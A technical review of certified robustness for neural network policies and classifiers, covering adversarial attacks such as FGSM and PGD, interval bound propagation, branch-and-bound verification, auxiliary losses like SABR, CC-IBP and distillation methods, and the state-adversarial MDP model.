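# Adversarial training with auxiliary losses for certified robustness of neural network policies

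## Policies, perturbed observations and certificates

A neural network policy is a neural network that chooses an agent's actions from what the agent observes, such as a joystick move from the pixels of a video game or motor torques from a robot's joint readings. A policy that performs very well can still fail when an attacker or a faulty sensor changes the observation slightly. Adversarial training makes such failures rarer by training the network on observations that an attack has altered, but it doesn't prove that the policy will withstand attacks that nobody tried. Certified robustness aims to provide a proof, called a certificate, that no change up to a stated size will alter the agent's action, or push its total reward below a stated level. Researchers add an extra term, an auxiliary loss, to what the network minimizes in training so that they can produce this proof afterwards.

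Most of the tools come from image classification, where a network gives one answer per picture. The subject is difficult largely because a policy instead acts hundreds or thousands of times in a row, and each action affects what it observes next.

### The agent loop

At each step, the environment is in some state and the agent receives an observation of it. The policy maps the observation to an action, or to probabilities from which the agent samples an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a numerical reward. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the sum of its rewards. Theory usually uses a discounted sum, in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts about 0.37 times as much as one received now. Scores reported in experiments are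 mostly undiscounted sums.

The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The value of the state, V(s), is the average of Q(s, a) over actions drawn from the policy. The advantage of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better or worse the expected return is when the agent takes that action than when it follows the policy in that state.

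Deep Q-learning trains a deep Q-network (DQN) to estimate a Q-value for each of a small set of actions, assuming the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. Training reduces the squared difference between Q(s, a) and a newer estimate, which is the reward just received plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state. The agent then takes the action with the highest Q-value. As an observation gradually changes, the agent therefore keeps choosing the same action until another action's Q-value becomes the highest, and then switches abruptly.

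Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy directly. It runs the current policy for a batch of steps, estimates the advantage of each action taken, and makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. PPO clips the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, often at 0.8 and 1.2, which removes the incentive to change the probability further in a single update. PPO also handles continuous actions such as torques. The network then typically outputs the centre of a bell curve from which the agent draws its action.

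### Small changes and large failures

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked trained policies for four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) by altering the pixels the network received. The policies were trained with DQN or one of two policy-gradient methods, TRPO and A3C. The attack used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes how a loss responds to each pixel, then moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Game frames have no labels giving the correct action, so the attack treated the policy's highest-scoring action as correct and pushed the output away from it.

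With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, a change of ε = 0.001 per pixel in many cases cut the score by half or more. An ordinary 8-bit image stores brightness in steps of 1/255, about 0.004, so converting the altered frame to that format erases the change. This shows how small the change is, but it also means that an attacker who could alter only an 8-bit screen could not deliver it. Other perturbations do not require access to the program's internal numbers. In Pong, for example, when the attacker could concentrate the same total change in a few pixels, the most effective attack was to add a false ball below the real one. An attacker also does not need the target network's weights. For most games, perturbations that Huang and colleagues computed on one policy also worked against another policy trained for the same game, though less well.

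A robustness claim must specify the perturbation budget ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make to an observation, and the norm used to measure it. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The two can differ a great deal. An Atari policy that takes in four frames of 84 × 84 pixels receives 28,224 numbers, so an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 permits a perturbation whose ℓ2 norm is 168 times as large, about 0.66.

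The perturbation budget ε can apply to each step or to the whole episode. A value of ε is hard to interpret without knowing which. In most experiments the attacker gets a fresh ε at every step. In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) instead set one budget for the whole episode. In the ℓ2 case, the square root of the sum of the squared ℓ2 norms of each step's perturbation may not exceed ε. If the attacker splits this budget evenly over 100 steps, it gets ε/10 per step, but it can also use the whole budget on a single step.

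### Attacking in training

FGSM takes one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller ones:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ)) )

Here L is the loss the attacker wants to raise, α is the step size, and Π moves any coordinate that has left the budget back to its edge. The method raises L but is called descent because it descends −L. With ε = 1/255, a pixel of brightness 0.500 must stay between roughly 0.496 and 0.504, however many steps the attack runs. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) ran ten steps of PGD within this budget against a standard DQN agent on Pong. The agent's score fell from 21, the highest possible, to −21, the lowest.

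Adversarial training puts such an attack inside the learning process. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that later work has used, for a classifier with weights θ, inputs x and labels y:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation δ that makes the loss largest for each input. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the perturbed inputs. In practice, PGD approximately solves the inner problem, and the optimizer then updates the weights, treating the perturbed input as the training example.

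If the inner maximum were exact and the resulting loss small enough, no allowed perturbation of those inputs could fool the network. PGD can't guarantee this, because the loss has many local peaks and each run climbs only one. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The losses it reached clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers took this as evidence that much higher peaks are hard to find with gradients, but granted that isolated ones might still exist.

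Adversarial training has a further problem when it is applied to agents rather than classifiers. An agent gathers its own training data, so an attack that makes its actions worse also makes the data it learns from worse. Zhang and colleagues trained PPO agents on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and measured their reward without attack. The agent trained normally earned about 3,168, while the one attacked on half of its training steps earned 174. This was a fairly naive version of adversarial training with a weak attack, so the result doesn't settle whether the approach can work for agents, but it explains why they looked for a term to add to the loss instead.

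### Upper and lower limits

A policy's nominal return is its expected return without attack. Its attacked return is its expected return under one particular attack, and its worst-case return is its expected return under the strongest possible attack within the budget. The worst-case return is usually impossible to compute. An attacked return gives only an upper bound on it, because the strongest attack lowers the expected return at least as much as any other attack within the budget.

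That upper limit can be very loose, as Zhang and colleagues' results for one undefended Hopper agent show. Under random noise, the agent earned a reward of 2,915. Within the same budget, an attack that follows the value estimates learned in training reduced the reward to 1,799, and one that simply changes the action as much as possible reduced it to 1,505. A stronger attack, which first learns a separate Q-function for the frozen policy, reduced it to 779, and combining the last two attacks reduced it to 734. Testing with random noise alone would have made the agent look fairly robust. The true worst case could be lower still, since 734 is only the lowest reward that these attacks found.

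The same problem had already appeared in image classification. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note that more advanced attacks defeated 13 published defences. The problem persists in recent work on policies, where the strongest attackers are trained networks whose strength depends on how well they are tuned. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found that the settings that produce the strongest attacker against one agent often produce a weak one against another. They ran 2,328 learned attackers against each agent, while earlier studies typically ran 30 to 200. Testing more attackers gives a tighter upper limit on an agent's worst-case performance, but an untested attacker could still push performance below that limit.

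An attack gives an upper bound on a policy's worst-case return, and a certificate gives a lower bound. Suppose a policy has a nominal return of 1,000. The strongest attack anyone has tried reduces it to 700, and a proof establishes that no attack within the budget can push the expected return below 400. The worst-case return then lies between 400 and 700. A stronger attack might lower the upper bound to 550, and a tighter proof might raise the lower bound to 500, without any change to the policy. The width of the gap reflects how uncertain we are about the worst-case return, and this uncertainty can make comparisons between policies misleading. A second policy with an attacked return of 900 and a certified return of 100 looks better by the first figure and worse by the second, but these figures don't determine which policy would do better in the worst case.

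### The auxiliary loss

Methods that seek robustness through the loss share one form, which Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, take as their starting point:

total loss = task loss + λ × robustness loss

The task loss is the one DQN or PPO would normally minimize. The robustness loss penalizes some form of sensitivity to perturbations, for example the largest change that an allowed perturbation could make to the action. The weight λ sets how much the robustness loss counts relative to the task loss. At λ = 0 the result is an ordinary agent, while too large a λ can produce an agent that reacts to very little, even when it should react. Researchers mostly choose λ by trial; Zhang and colleagues tried six values between 0.003 and 1 for PPO. Oikarinen and colleagues instead weight the task loss by κ and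 the robustness loss by 1 − κ, which is equivalent, up to overall scale, to setting λ = (1 − κ)/κ.

The robustness loss usually contains a maximum over perturbations, as in adversarial training, and there are two ways to handle it. One is to run an attack such as PGD and penalize what it finds, which underestimates the maximum whenever the attack misses the worst case. The other is to compute and penalize a bound on the network's output that provably holds for every input within the perturbation budget. This bound overestimates the maximum, so reducing it lowers the limit on what any attack within the budget can do.

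Zhang and colleagues trained two DQN agents on Pong, one using guaranteed bounds and the other using PGD. Both scored a perfect 21, with no attack and under a ten-step PGD attack. At every step of the first agent's recorded games, the verifier could prove that no perturbation within the budget would change the action. It could not prove this at any step for the agent trained with PGD. That agent's actions may have been just as stable, but its training did nothing to keep the provable bounds narrow, and the verifier can't prove stability when the bounds are too wide.

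### Certified actions and certified episodes

The verifier proved an action certificate on Pong, which guarantees that no perturbation within the attacker's budget can change the chosen action at a given state. For a DQN agent, the proof compares Q-values. Suppose the agent picks "up", and the guaranteed bounds place the Q-value of "up" between 4.1 and 5.0 and that of "down" between 3.2 and 3.9 for every allowed observation. The ranges do not overlap, so the agent still picks "up". If the range for "down" reached 4.3, the certificate would fail, even if no allowed perturbation could actually reverse the order. With continuous actions, almost any perturbation changes the output slightly, so a weaker certificate limits how far the action can move.

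The action certification rate (ACR) is the share of steps in recorded runs at which the verifier can certify that the chosen action will not change. For the DQN agents that Zhang and colleagues trained using guaranteed bounds, with ε = 1/255, the ACR was 1.000 on Pong and Freeway, 0.984 on BankHeist and 0.475 on RoadRunner. More than half of the RoadRunner agent's actions lacked a certificate, yet its average score was about 44,700 under 50 steps of PGD and about 44,600 without any attack. These results don't show whether the bounds were too loose to certify actions that were in fact robust or the attack was too weak to find damaging perturbations.

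An episode certificate covers a whole run. It may guarantee a lower limit on return, which is what Li and colleagues mean by certification, or that the agent never enters an unsafe state. Certifying individual actions does not always certify the episode. If a single step lacks a certificate, an attacker may change the action there and lead the agent into states that no recorded run visited and the existing certificates do not cover. When a run has a certificate at every step, as on Pong, an attacker cannot lower its return, given the same starting conditions and the same chance events in the game.

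Oikarinen and colleagues decline to call training methods of this kind "certified defenses" because training cannot provide certificates for unchecked inputs. The auxiliary loss makes a proof more likely to succeed, but someone still has to run the proof for each state.

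## Bounding a network's output and training on the bound

To prove that an attacker cannot change an action, a verifier computes which outputs the network could give across all the observations the attacker could produce. Researchers developed this calculation, and the losses that help it succeed, mainly on image classifiers. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, much as a DQN agent picks the action with the highest Q-value, so most of the methods carry over to policies.

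### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts with an interval for each input, such as a pixel's brightness plus or minus ε. It then computes an interval for every neuron, layer by layer up to the outputs, and for many networks this requires only two rules.

A linear layer computes Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b a list of constants. If the input intervals have centres c and radii r, the output intervals have

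centre = Wc + b,  radius = |W| r

where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. A negative weight turns an interval around but doesn't make it narrower, which is why the signs drop out of the radius.

A ReLU outputs max(0, x). Its output never falls as its input rises, so IBP applies it to both ends of the interval, turning [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. For example, [−1, 3] becomes [0, 3].

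At the last layer, the verifier computes a lower bound on the margin over each rival class, meaning the correct class's score minus the rival's. If every lower bound is above zero, no perturbation within the budget can change the classification. The whole procedure takes about as much work as two ordinary passes through the network, one for the centres and one for the radii.

The resulting bounds are always valid, but they can be very loose. Consider a network with one input x in [0.9, 1.1]. Two hidden units both compute ReLU(x), and the output is their difference, so it is always 0. IBP gives each unit the interval [0.9, 1.1], with centre 1 and radius 0.1. The output weights are 1 and −1, so the output has centre 1 − 1 = 0 and radius 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, and IBP returns [−0.2, 0.2]. The output could reach 0.2 only if one unit were at 1.1 while the other was at 0.9. That can't happen because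 both units depend on the same x, but IBP ignores this dependence when it combines their intervals.

The same looseness can make a proof fail on a robust network. In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) describe a one-layer network in which the wrong class always scores at least 0.3 below the right one. IBP can only prove that the wrong class scores at most 0.6 above the right one, so it cannot certify the network.

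### Linear limits

A convex relaxation keeps some of the information that interval bounds lose. The common linear version bounds each ReLU above and below by linear functions of its input. When the whole input interval is positive, the ReLU passes its input through unchanged, so both functions are x. In the example above, the output is then x − x = 0, which is exact.

The relaxation loses precision only at unstable ReLUs, meaning those whose input interval [l, u] contains zero. The graph of such a ReLU bends at zero, so no single line can match it over the whole interval. The tightest upper line, u(x − l)/(u − l), joins the two ends of the graph, and any line sx with 0 ≤ s ≤ 1 is a valid lower bound.

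Suppose x can now lie in [−1, 1]. IBP gives each hidden unit the interval [0, 1] and the output [−1, 1]. In the relaxation, the upper line is (x + 1)/2, and with s = ½ the lower line is x/2. The output is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = ½, and by symmetry at least −½. This interval is half as wide as IBP's, though the true output is still 0. With a slope of s = 0 or s = 1, the relaxation would do no better than IBP.

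In a deeper network, the verifier substitutes these lines backwards through the layers until the output's bounds are linear functions of the original pixels. It can then find the worst case by setting each pixel to one end of its range, according to the sign of its coefficient. Tighter relaxations treat several units together or use more elaborate convex sets. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) note in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* that tighter bounds generally take more computation.

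### Branch-and-bound

IBP and convex relaxations are incomplete, so when the lower bound on a margin is negative, the network may or may not be robust. A complete verifier determines which if it has enough time, and most complete verifiers use branch-and-bound.

The verifier first computes a lower bound on the margin with a relaxation. If the bound is positive, the property is proved. The verifier also runs an attack, and if this finds a perturbation with a negative margin, the network is not robust and the search can stop. If neither happens, the verifier typically picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem into two cases, one where the unit's input is positive and one where it is negative. The unit is linear within each case, so the relaxation gets tighter, and the verifier repeats the procedure on both. The property holds if every case ends in a proof. In the example with x in [−1,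 1], one split is enough, because both units equal x when x is positive and 0 when x is negative, so the output is 0 in both cases.

The number of cases can double with every split, so thirty unstable ReLUs could require more than a billion cases, and image classifiers have thousands of units. The problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every network. Researchers set a time limit and count an undecided image as uncertified. De Palma (2026) allows up to 600 seconds per image in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, and Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) allow 1,000 in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. These limits are tolerable for a fixed test set, but a policy needs a new proof at every step. At 600 seconds per proof, an episode of 1,000 steps could take almost seven days to check.

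### Why most networks get useless bounds

The radius rule explains why IBP usually fails on a network not trained for it. If all the inputs to a linear layer have the same radius, each neuron's output radius is the input radius times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Müller and colleagues found that this sum is between 10 and 100 in most linear and convolutional layers. ReLU layers shrink the intervals somewhat, but not enough to compensate. If each of seven linear layers multiplies the radius by only 10, and each of the six ReLU layers between them halves it, an input radius of 2/255 grows to more than 1,200 at the output, which is too wide to determine which class will win.

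The network's real outputs vary far less than this, because the effects of positive and negative weights largely cancel, as they did in the two-unit example. Ordinary training does not penalize such cancellation, and neither does adversarial training, because its loss depends only on the outputs the network actually produces on attacked images.

More powerful verifiers offer only limited help. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Müller and colleagues counted the unstable ReLUs in networks trained for a budget of 2/255. (All the budgets for classifiers here use the ℓ∞ norm.) They found that 65.5% were unstable in a network trained on PGD attacks, compared with 1.18% in one trained on IBP bounds. They used IBP to identify unstable units, so the first figure overstates how many can actually switch on or off. Even so, a branch-and-bound verifier has a huge number of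 cases to consider in the PGD-trained network.

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, one of the networks that De Palma trained on attacks withstood AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, on 73.3% of test images, but branch-and-bound could certify only 1.2% of the first 500. At 8/255 the figures were 41.6% and zero. The Pong agent trained on PGD showed the same pattern. For most of the CIFAR-10 images that withstood AutoAttack, we don't know whether a successful perturbation exists.

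### Training on the IBP loss

The obvious remedy is to put the guaranteed bound into the loss. With two classes, the usual cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the margin. The loss falls as the margin rises, so replacing z with its guaranteed lower bound z̲ gives an upper bound on the loss under any allowed perturbation. This is the verified loss:

L_ver = L(−z̲, y)

With more classes, z̲ contains one lower bound for each rival class. The interval rules consist of multiplications, additions and maxima, so the optimizer can follow the gradient of L_ver back through them and adjust the weights to narrow the intervals. Training on the full budget from the start tends to be unstable, so trainers begin with a budget of zero and gradually raise it to ε, a phase known as ramp-up.

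Training with IBP has consistently given better results than training with tighter relaxations, even though IBP is the loosest method. Müller and colleagues, following earlier work by Jovanović and co-workers, explain that the tighter methods produce losses that are much harder to optimize. Training with IBP also changes the network so that IBP bounds, which are too loose to be useful on an ordinary network, can become quite tight.

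Training on the bound reduces clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. The lower bound on a margin is the centre of its interval minus the radius, so training can raise it by increasing the centre or reducing the radius. Suppose the centre is 4 and the radius 5. The lower bound is −1 and the verified loss is 1.31. If the optimizer halves the weights of the last layer, the centre becomes 2 and the radius 2.5. The lower bound rises to −0.5 and the verified loss falls to 0.97, even though the centre is lower. Halving the last layer's weights alone changes no classification, but the same pressure to reduce the radius acts on every layer, and in earlier layers it can suppress the response to fine detail that the network needs to tell classes apart.

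Müller and colleagues found signs of this in the trained networks. On individual CIFAR-10 images, 26.2% of the ReLUs were active in the network trained with IBP, compared with 36.5% in the one trained on PGD attacks. In the published results they compare against, IBP training reached 66.8% clean accuracy and 52.9% certified accuracy at 2/255, and 48.9% and 35.0% at 8/255. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network provably classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. De Palma's adversarially trained networks had clean accuracies of 88.2% at 2/255 and 78.2% at 8/255, but their certified accuracy was close to zero.

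### Small boxes around an attack

IBP training computes the loss from an interval that can be mostly approximation error, while adversarial training uses a single point. More recent losses combine the two approaches. For example, Müller and colleagues propose SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions), which applies IBP to a small part of the allowed region, chosen to contain a strong attack.

Training first runs PGD within the full budget ε to find an adversarial example. It then takes a box of radius τε, where τ is a fraction between 0 and 1, and places the box's centre x′ as close to the adversarial example as it can while keeping the whole box inside the budget. The loss is

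L_SABR = L(−z̲(x′, τε), y)

where z̲(x′, τε) is the IBP lower bound on the margins over the small box. Take a pixel with brightness 100 on the 0–255 scale, a budget of 2 and τ = 0.05. If PGD pushes the pixel to 102, the centre of the box moves back to 101.9, and IBP works with the interval from 101.8 to 102 instead of the one from 98 to 102. As τ shrinks to zero, SABR turns into adversarial training, and at τ = 1 it is IBP training.

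Shrinking the box typically shrinks the output intervals more than proportionally. For example, a ReLU whose input is centred at −1 with a radius of 2 has inputs from −3 to 1 and outputs from 0 to 1. With a radius of 0.5, its output is always 0, so it adds nothing to the width of the output interval. Müller and colleagues prove that the average output radius of a ReLU grows faster than linearly with the input radius when input centres are more often negative than positive, which was the case in the trained networks they examined.

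On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR raised clean accuracy from 66.8% to 79.2% and certified accuracy from 52.9% to 62.8%, compared with IBP training. At 8/255, it raised clean accuracy by about 3.5 points, but certified accuracy only from 35.0% to 35.1%.

### Mixing the attack and the bound directly

De Palma and colleagues get a similar effect without a small box. Their losses CC-IBP and MTL-IBP use an adversarial example x_adv and the IBP bound over the full budget, and mix them with a weight α between 0 and 1. CC-IBP mixes the margins and then computes the loss:

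L_CC = L(−[(1 − α) z(x_adv) + α z̲], y)

MTL-IBP computes both losses and then mixes those:

L_MTL = (1 − α) L_adv + α L_ver

where L_adv is the loss at x_adv. Up to overall scale, MTL-IBP is the familiar sum of a task loss and a weighted robustness loss, with λ = α/(1 − α) and the attacked loss in place of the ordinary one.

Suppose there are two classes, the attack finds a margin of 2, and IBP can guarantee only that the margin is at least −4. The adversarial loss is ln(1 + e⁻²) = 0.13 and the verified loss is ln(1 + e⁴) = 4.02. With α = 0.1, CC-IBP mixes the margins to get 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−4) = 1.4, which gives a loss of 0.22. MTL-IBP mixes the losses to get 0.9 × 0.13 + 0.1 × 4.02 = 0.52. Under cross-entropy, the MTL-IBP loss is never lower than the CC-IBP loss for the same α, and here the loose bound raises it much more.

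De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses expressive if it rises continuously from the adversarial loss at α = 0 to the verified loss at α = 1 and stays between them. SABR also meets this definition, with τ in place of α. They argue that covering this range matters more than the particular formula, because it lets a trainer choose how much of the loose bound to include for a given budget and verifier.

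None of these losses has to be an upper bound on the true worst-case loss. In the example, suppose the attack missed the worst allowed perturbation, which gives a margin of 0.5. The true worst-case loss is then 0.47, which CC-IBP underestimates and MTL-IBP overestimates. SABR can also underestimate the worst-case loss, since it covers only the small box. Training only has to produce weights on which a proof is likely to succeed, because a verifier checks the full budget afterwards and issues the certificate. If the training loss was too low, the verifier may certify fewer images, but it won't certify any wrongly.

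The choice of verifier therefore affects which training loss works best. When Müller and colleagues reduced τ from 1, the share of images that IBP could certify fell quickly. The share that branch-and-bound could certify first rose, because the networks became more accurate, and fell only once the boxes were too small to keep the networks verifiable. De Palma and colleagues saw similar behaviour with α. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where branch-and-bound is less effective, the best trade-offs were near α = 0.5. At 2/255, they were near 0.01 for CC-IBP and between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP.

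They also tested the common assumption that a training loss should match the worst-case loss as closely as possible. They estimated the worst-case loss on 100 held-out CIFAR-10 images by running branch-and-bound for 15 seconds on each margin. The models with the lowest sum of clean and worst-case loss were not necessarily those whose training loss best matched this estimate. Overestimating the worst-case loss worked better at a perturbation radius of 2/255, while underestimating it worked better at 8/255.

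CC-IBP reached 80.1% clean and 63.8% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, slightly above SABR's published figures. The gap was much larger on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. There, CC-IBP reached 38.6% clean and 26.4% certified accuracy at 1/255, against 28.9% and 20.5% for SABR. But when De Palma and colleagues tuned SABR themselves, it performed about as well as their own losses. They take this as support for their view that the exact formula for the loss matters little. It also suggests that most of the nearly ten-point gap in clean accuracy on TinyImageNet came from tuning.

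### Learning from a network that cannot be certified

Adversarially trained networks are accurate and hard to fool but nearly impossible to certify. Work from 2026 uses distillation to try to pass on their strengths, training a student network to imitate an adversarially trained teacher network with the same architecture.

De Palma adds an imitation term to CC-IBP and calls the result CC-Dist. The student imitates the teacher's features, which are the activations that feed the last layer. For each feature, the method mixes the student's value on the attacked image with the student's IBP limits, using the same α as the main loss, to get a range. The imitation term is the squared distance from the teacher's value on the clean image to the farther end of that range, summed over all features. Reducing this term pulls the student's features towards the teacher's and narrows the student's intervals.

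Over six training runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-Dist raised mean clean accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and mean certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap for either measure. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, clean accuracy rose from 41.3% to 43.9% and certified accuracy from 26.5% to 27.6%. On ImageNet shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, also at 1/255, clean accuracy rose from 26.4% to 28.6% and certified accuracy from 13.6% to 14.1%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the teacher raised clean accuracy by about one percentage point, but certified accuracy was 35.1% with the teacher and 34.9% without, a difference well within the noise.

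Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, leave the features alone and have the student imitate the teacher's class probabilities. Their loss, AD-CERT, has the same shape as MTL-IBP:

L = (1 − α) KL(P_teacher(x) ‖ P_student(x_adv)) + α L_ver

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, so training pushes the student to give an attacked image the probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling however large the margin grows, whereas the teacher's probabilities set a finite target. If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.90 and "dog" 0.05, the best margin between them is ln(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the objective smoother.

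AD-CERT reached 79.2% clean and 65.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 53.7% and 35.8% at 8/255, and 40.1% and 28.2% on TinyImageNet at 1/255. Compared with the published CC-Dist results, it has lower clean accuracy and slightly higher certified accuracy.

Melis and colleagues also trained CC-Dist in their own setup, with the same teacher, software and verifier as AD-CERT. The gap in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was much wider there, with AD-CERT at 65.2% and CC-Dist at 59.8%. Much of the gap probably comes from the settings, since De Palma's own runs of CC-Dist averaged 64.4% on the same dataset and perturbation budget. Melis and colleagues used a different teacher from De Palma's and settings they had chosen for AD-CERT, and they acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the gap.

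### How much of the progress is tuning

Kaulen and colleagues argue that this problem affects the whole field. Every method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, but most papers report a single configuration, often tuned by hand until it compared well with earlier work. If one method reaches 80% clean and 63% certified accuracy, and another reaches 78% and 64%, it's unclear which is better, and different settings might have reversed the order.

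They propose comparing Pareto fronts instead. A configuration is on a method's Pareto front if no other configuration of that method is at least as good on both measures and better on one. To find each front, they ran an automated search of 300 trials for each method on each benchmark, varying the learning rate, ramp-up length, attack strength and mixing weights. They used low-compute incomplete verifiers during the search, then checked representative configurations from the resulting front with branch-and-bound.

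The table gives clean and certified accuracy in percent. For Kaulen and colleagues it shows the configuration they matched to each method's original publication.

| Method | Trained and tuned by | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | earlier published work | 66.8 / 52.9 | 48.9 / 35.0 | 25.9 / 17.9 |
| IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 71.4 / 55.5 | 52.6 / 35.1 | 34.2 / 20.8 |
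| SABR | Müller and colleagues | 79.2 / 62.8 | 52.4 / 35.1 | 28.9 / 20.5 |
| SABR | Kaulen and colleagues | 82.0 / 64.1 | 54.9 / 35.0 | 40.6 / 28.9 |
| MTL-IBP | De Palma and colleagues | 80.1 / 63.2 | 53.4 / 35.4 | 37.6 / 26.1 |
| MTL-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 80.0 / 64.0 | 55.3 / 34.5 | 39.8 / 30.5 |
| CC-Dist | De Palma | 81.6 / 64.4 | 55.2 / 35.1 | 43.9 / 27.6 |
| CC-Dist | Melis and colleagues | 81.0 / 59.8 | 54.3 / 34.6 | 43.8 / 23.6 |
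| AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |

Better tuning improved the older methods considerably, though plain IBP remains far behind at 2/255. It also makes the benefit of distillation harder to judge. On TinyImageNet, the retuned MTL-IBP, which has no teacher, reaches a certified accuracy about two points higher than AD-CERT's at nearly the same clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the retuned SABR is within half a point of CC-Dist on both clean and certified accuracy. However, Kaulen and colleagues didn't retune the distillation methods, which might also improve, and the verifiers and time limits differ between papers. De Palma's comparison shows that a teacher helps CC-IBP under fixed conditions, but not that it helps more than a thorough search over settings.

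Small differences are also suspect because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings by looking at the test set, which is supposed to measure performance on images not used in training or tuning. De Palma and colleagues state that they did so to match earlier practice, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same for their main results. When Kaulen and colleagues instead tuned on a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images and evaluated on the test set, every front at 2/255 got worse. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. Part of the drop may come from having fewer images to train on, since some were held out for tuning.

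At 8/255, certified accuracy stays close to 35% for every method in the table, despite new losses and better tuning. SortNet, a network whose architecture limits how quickly its output can change, reaches 40.4% certified accuracy with 54.8% clean accuracy. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limitation at budgets of this size.

Kaulen and colleagues also want researchers to focus on networks that are quick to verify, rather than keep raising time limits to certify a few more images. Checking the SABR configurations for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,585 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image and 227 hours with a limit of 100 seconds, and the Pareto front was the same.

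## Perturbations over many steps and losses that keep the action unchanged

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so an attacker's perturbation can reduce reward only slightly at first but greatly later. Zhang and colleagues modeled this situation as a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). They used the model to bound how much return an agent can lose when perturbations change its actions, then derived auxiliary losses that keep those changes small.

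### An attacker who controls the observations

An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards R(s, a, s′), a discount factor γ, and the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′. The SA-MDP adds a set B(s) of all the observations the attacker may show the agent when the true state is s. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, for example, B(s) contains every observation within ε of s in each coordinate.

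At each step, the attacker sees the true state s and picks an observation ŝ from B(s). The agent samples its action from π(· | ŝ), the action probabilities its policy gives for that observation. The next state and the reward depend on that action and the true state s, not on ŝ. For instance, a false GPS reading doesn't change where a car is, but it makes the car steer as if it were somewhere else.

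Older models of uncertainty don't cover observation errors chosen to exploit the agent's weaknesses. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent sees the true state, but the environment may respond to its actions in the worst way allowed. This suits a robot whose weight or friction may vary. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the observations are unreliable, but their errors follow fixed probabilities.

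For a fixed policy π, the worst-case value Ṽ(s) is the expected discounted return from state s under the strongest attack. It satisfies

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ Ṽ(s′)]

The attacker works out what action each permitted observation would make the agent take, then shows the observation with the worst consequences for the agent. These consequences include Ṽ(s′), the worst-case value of the next state, so the strongest attacker will do less damage now if that lets it do more later. A PGD attack designed only to change the current action ignores this term.

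Zhang and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess for Ṽ converges to the true values, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. They also prove that the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process, in which its action is the observation it shows the agent and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. A strongest attacker therefore exists, and it needs neither randomness nor memory. An Atari game has far too many states for the exact calculation, but because the attacker faces a Markov decision process, researchers can train it by ordinary reinforcement learning, as later work did.

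All this assumes a separate budget for each step. If the attacker had one budget for the whole episode, its best choice would also depend on how much of the budget was left.

### Three states in which the ordinary optimum earns nothing

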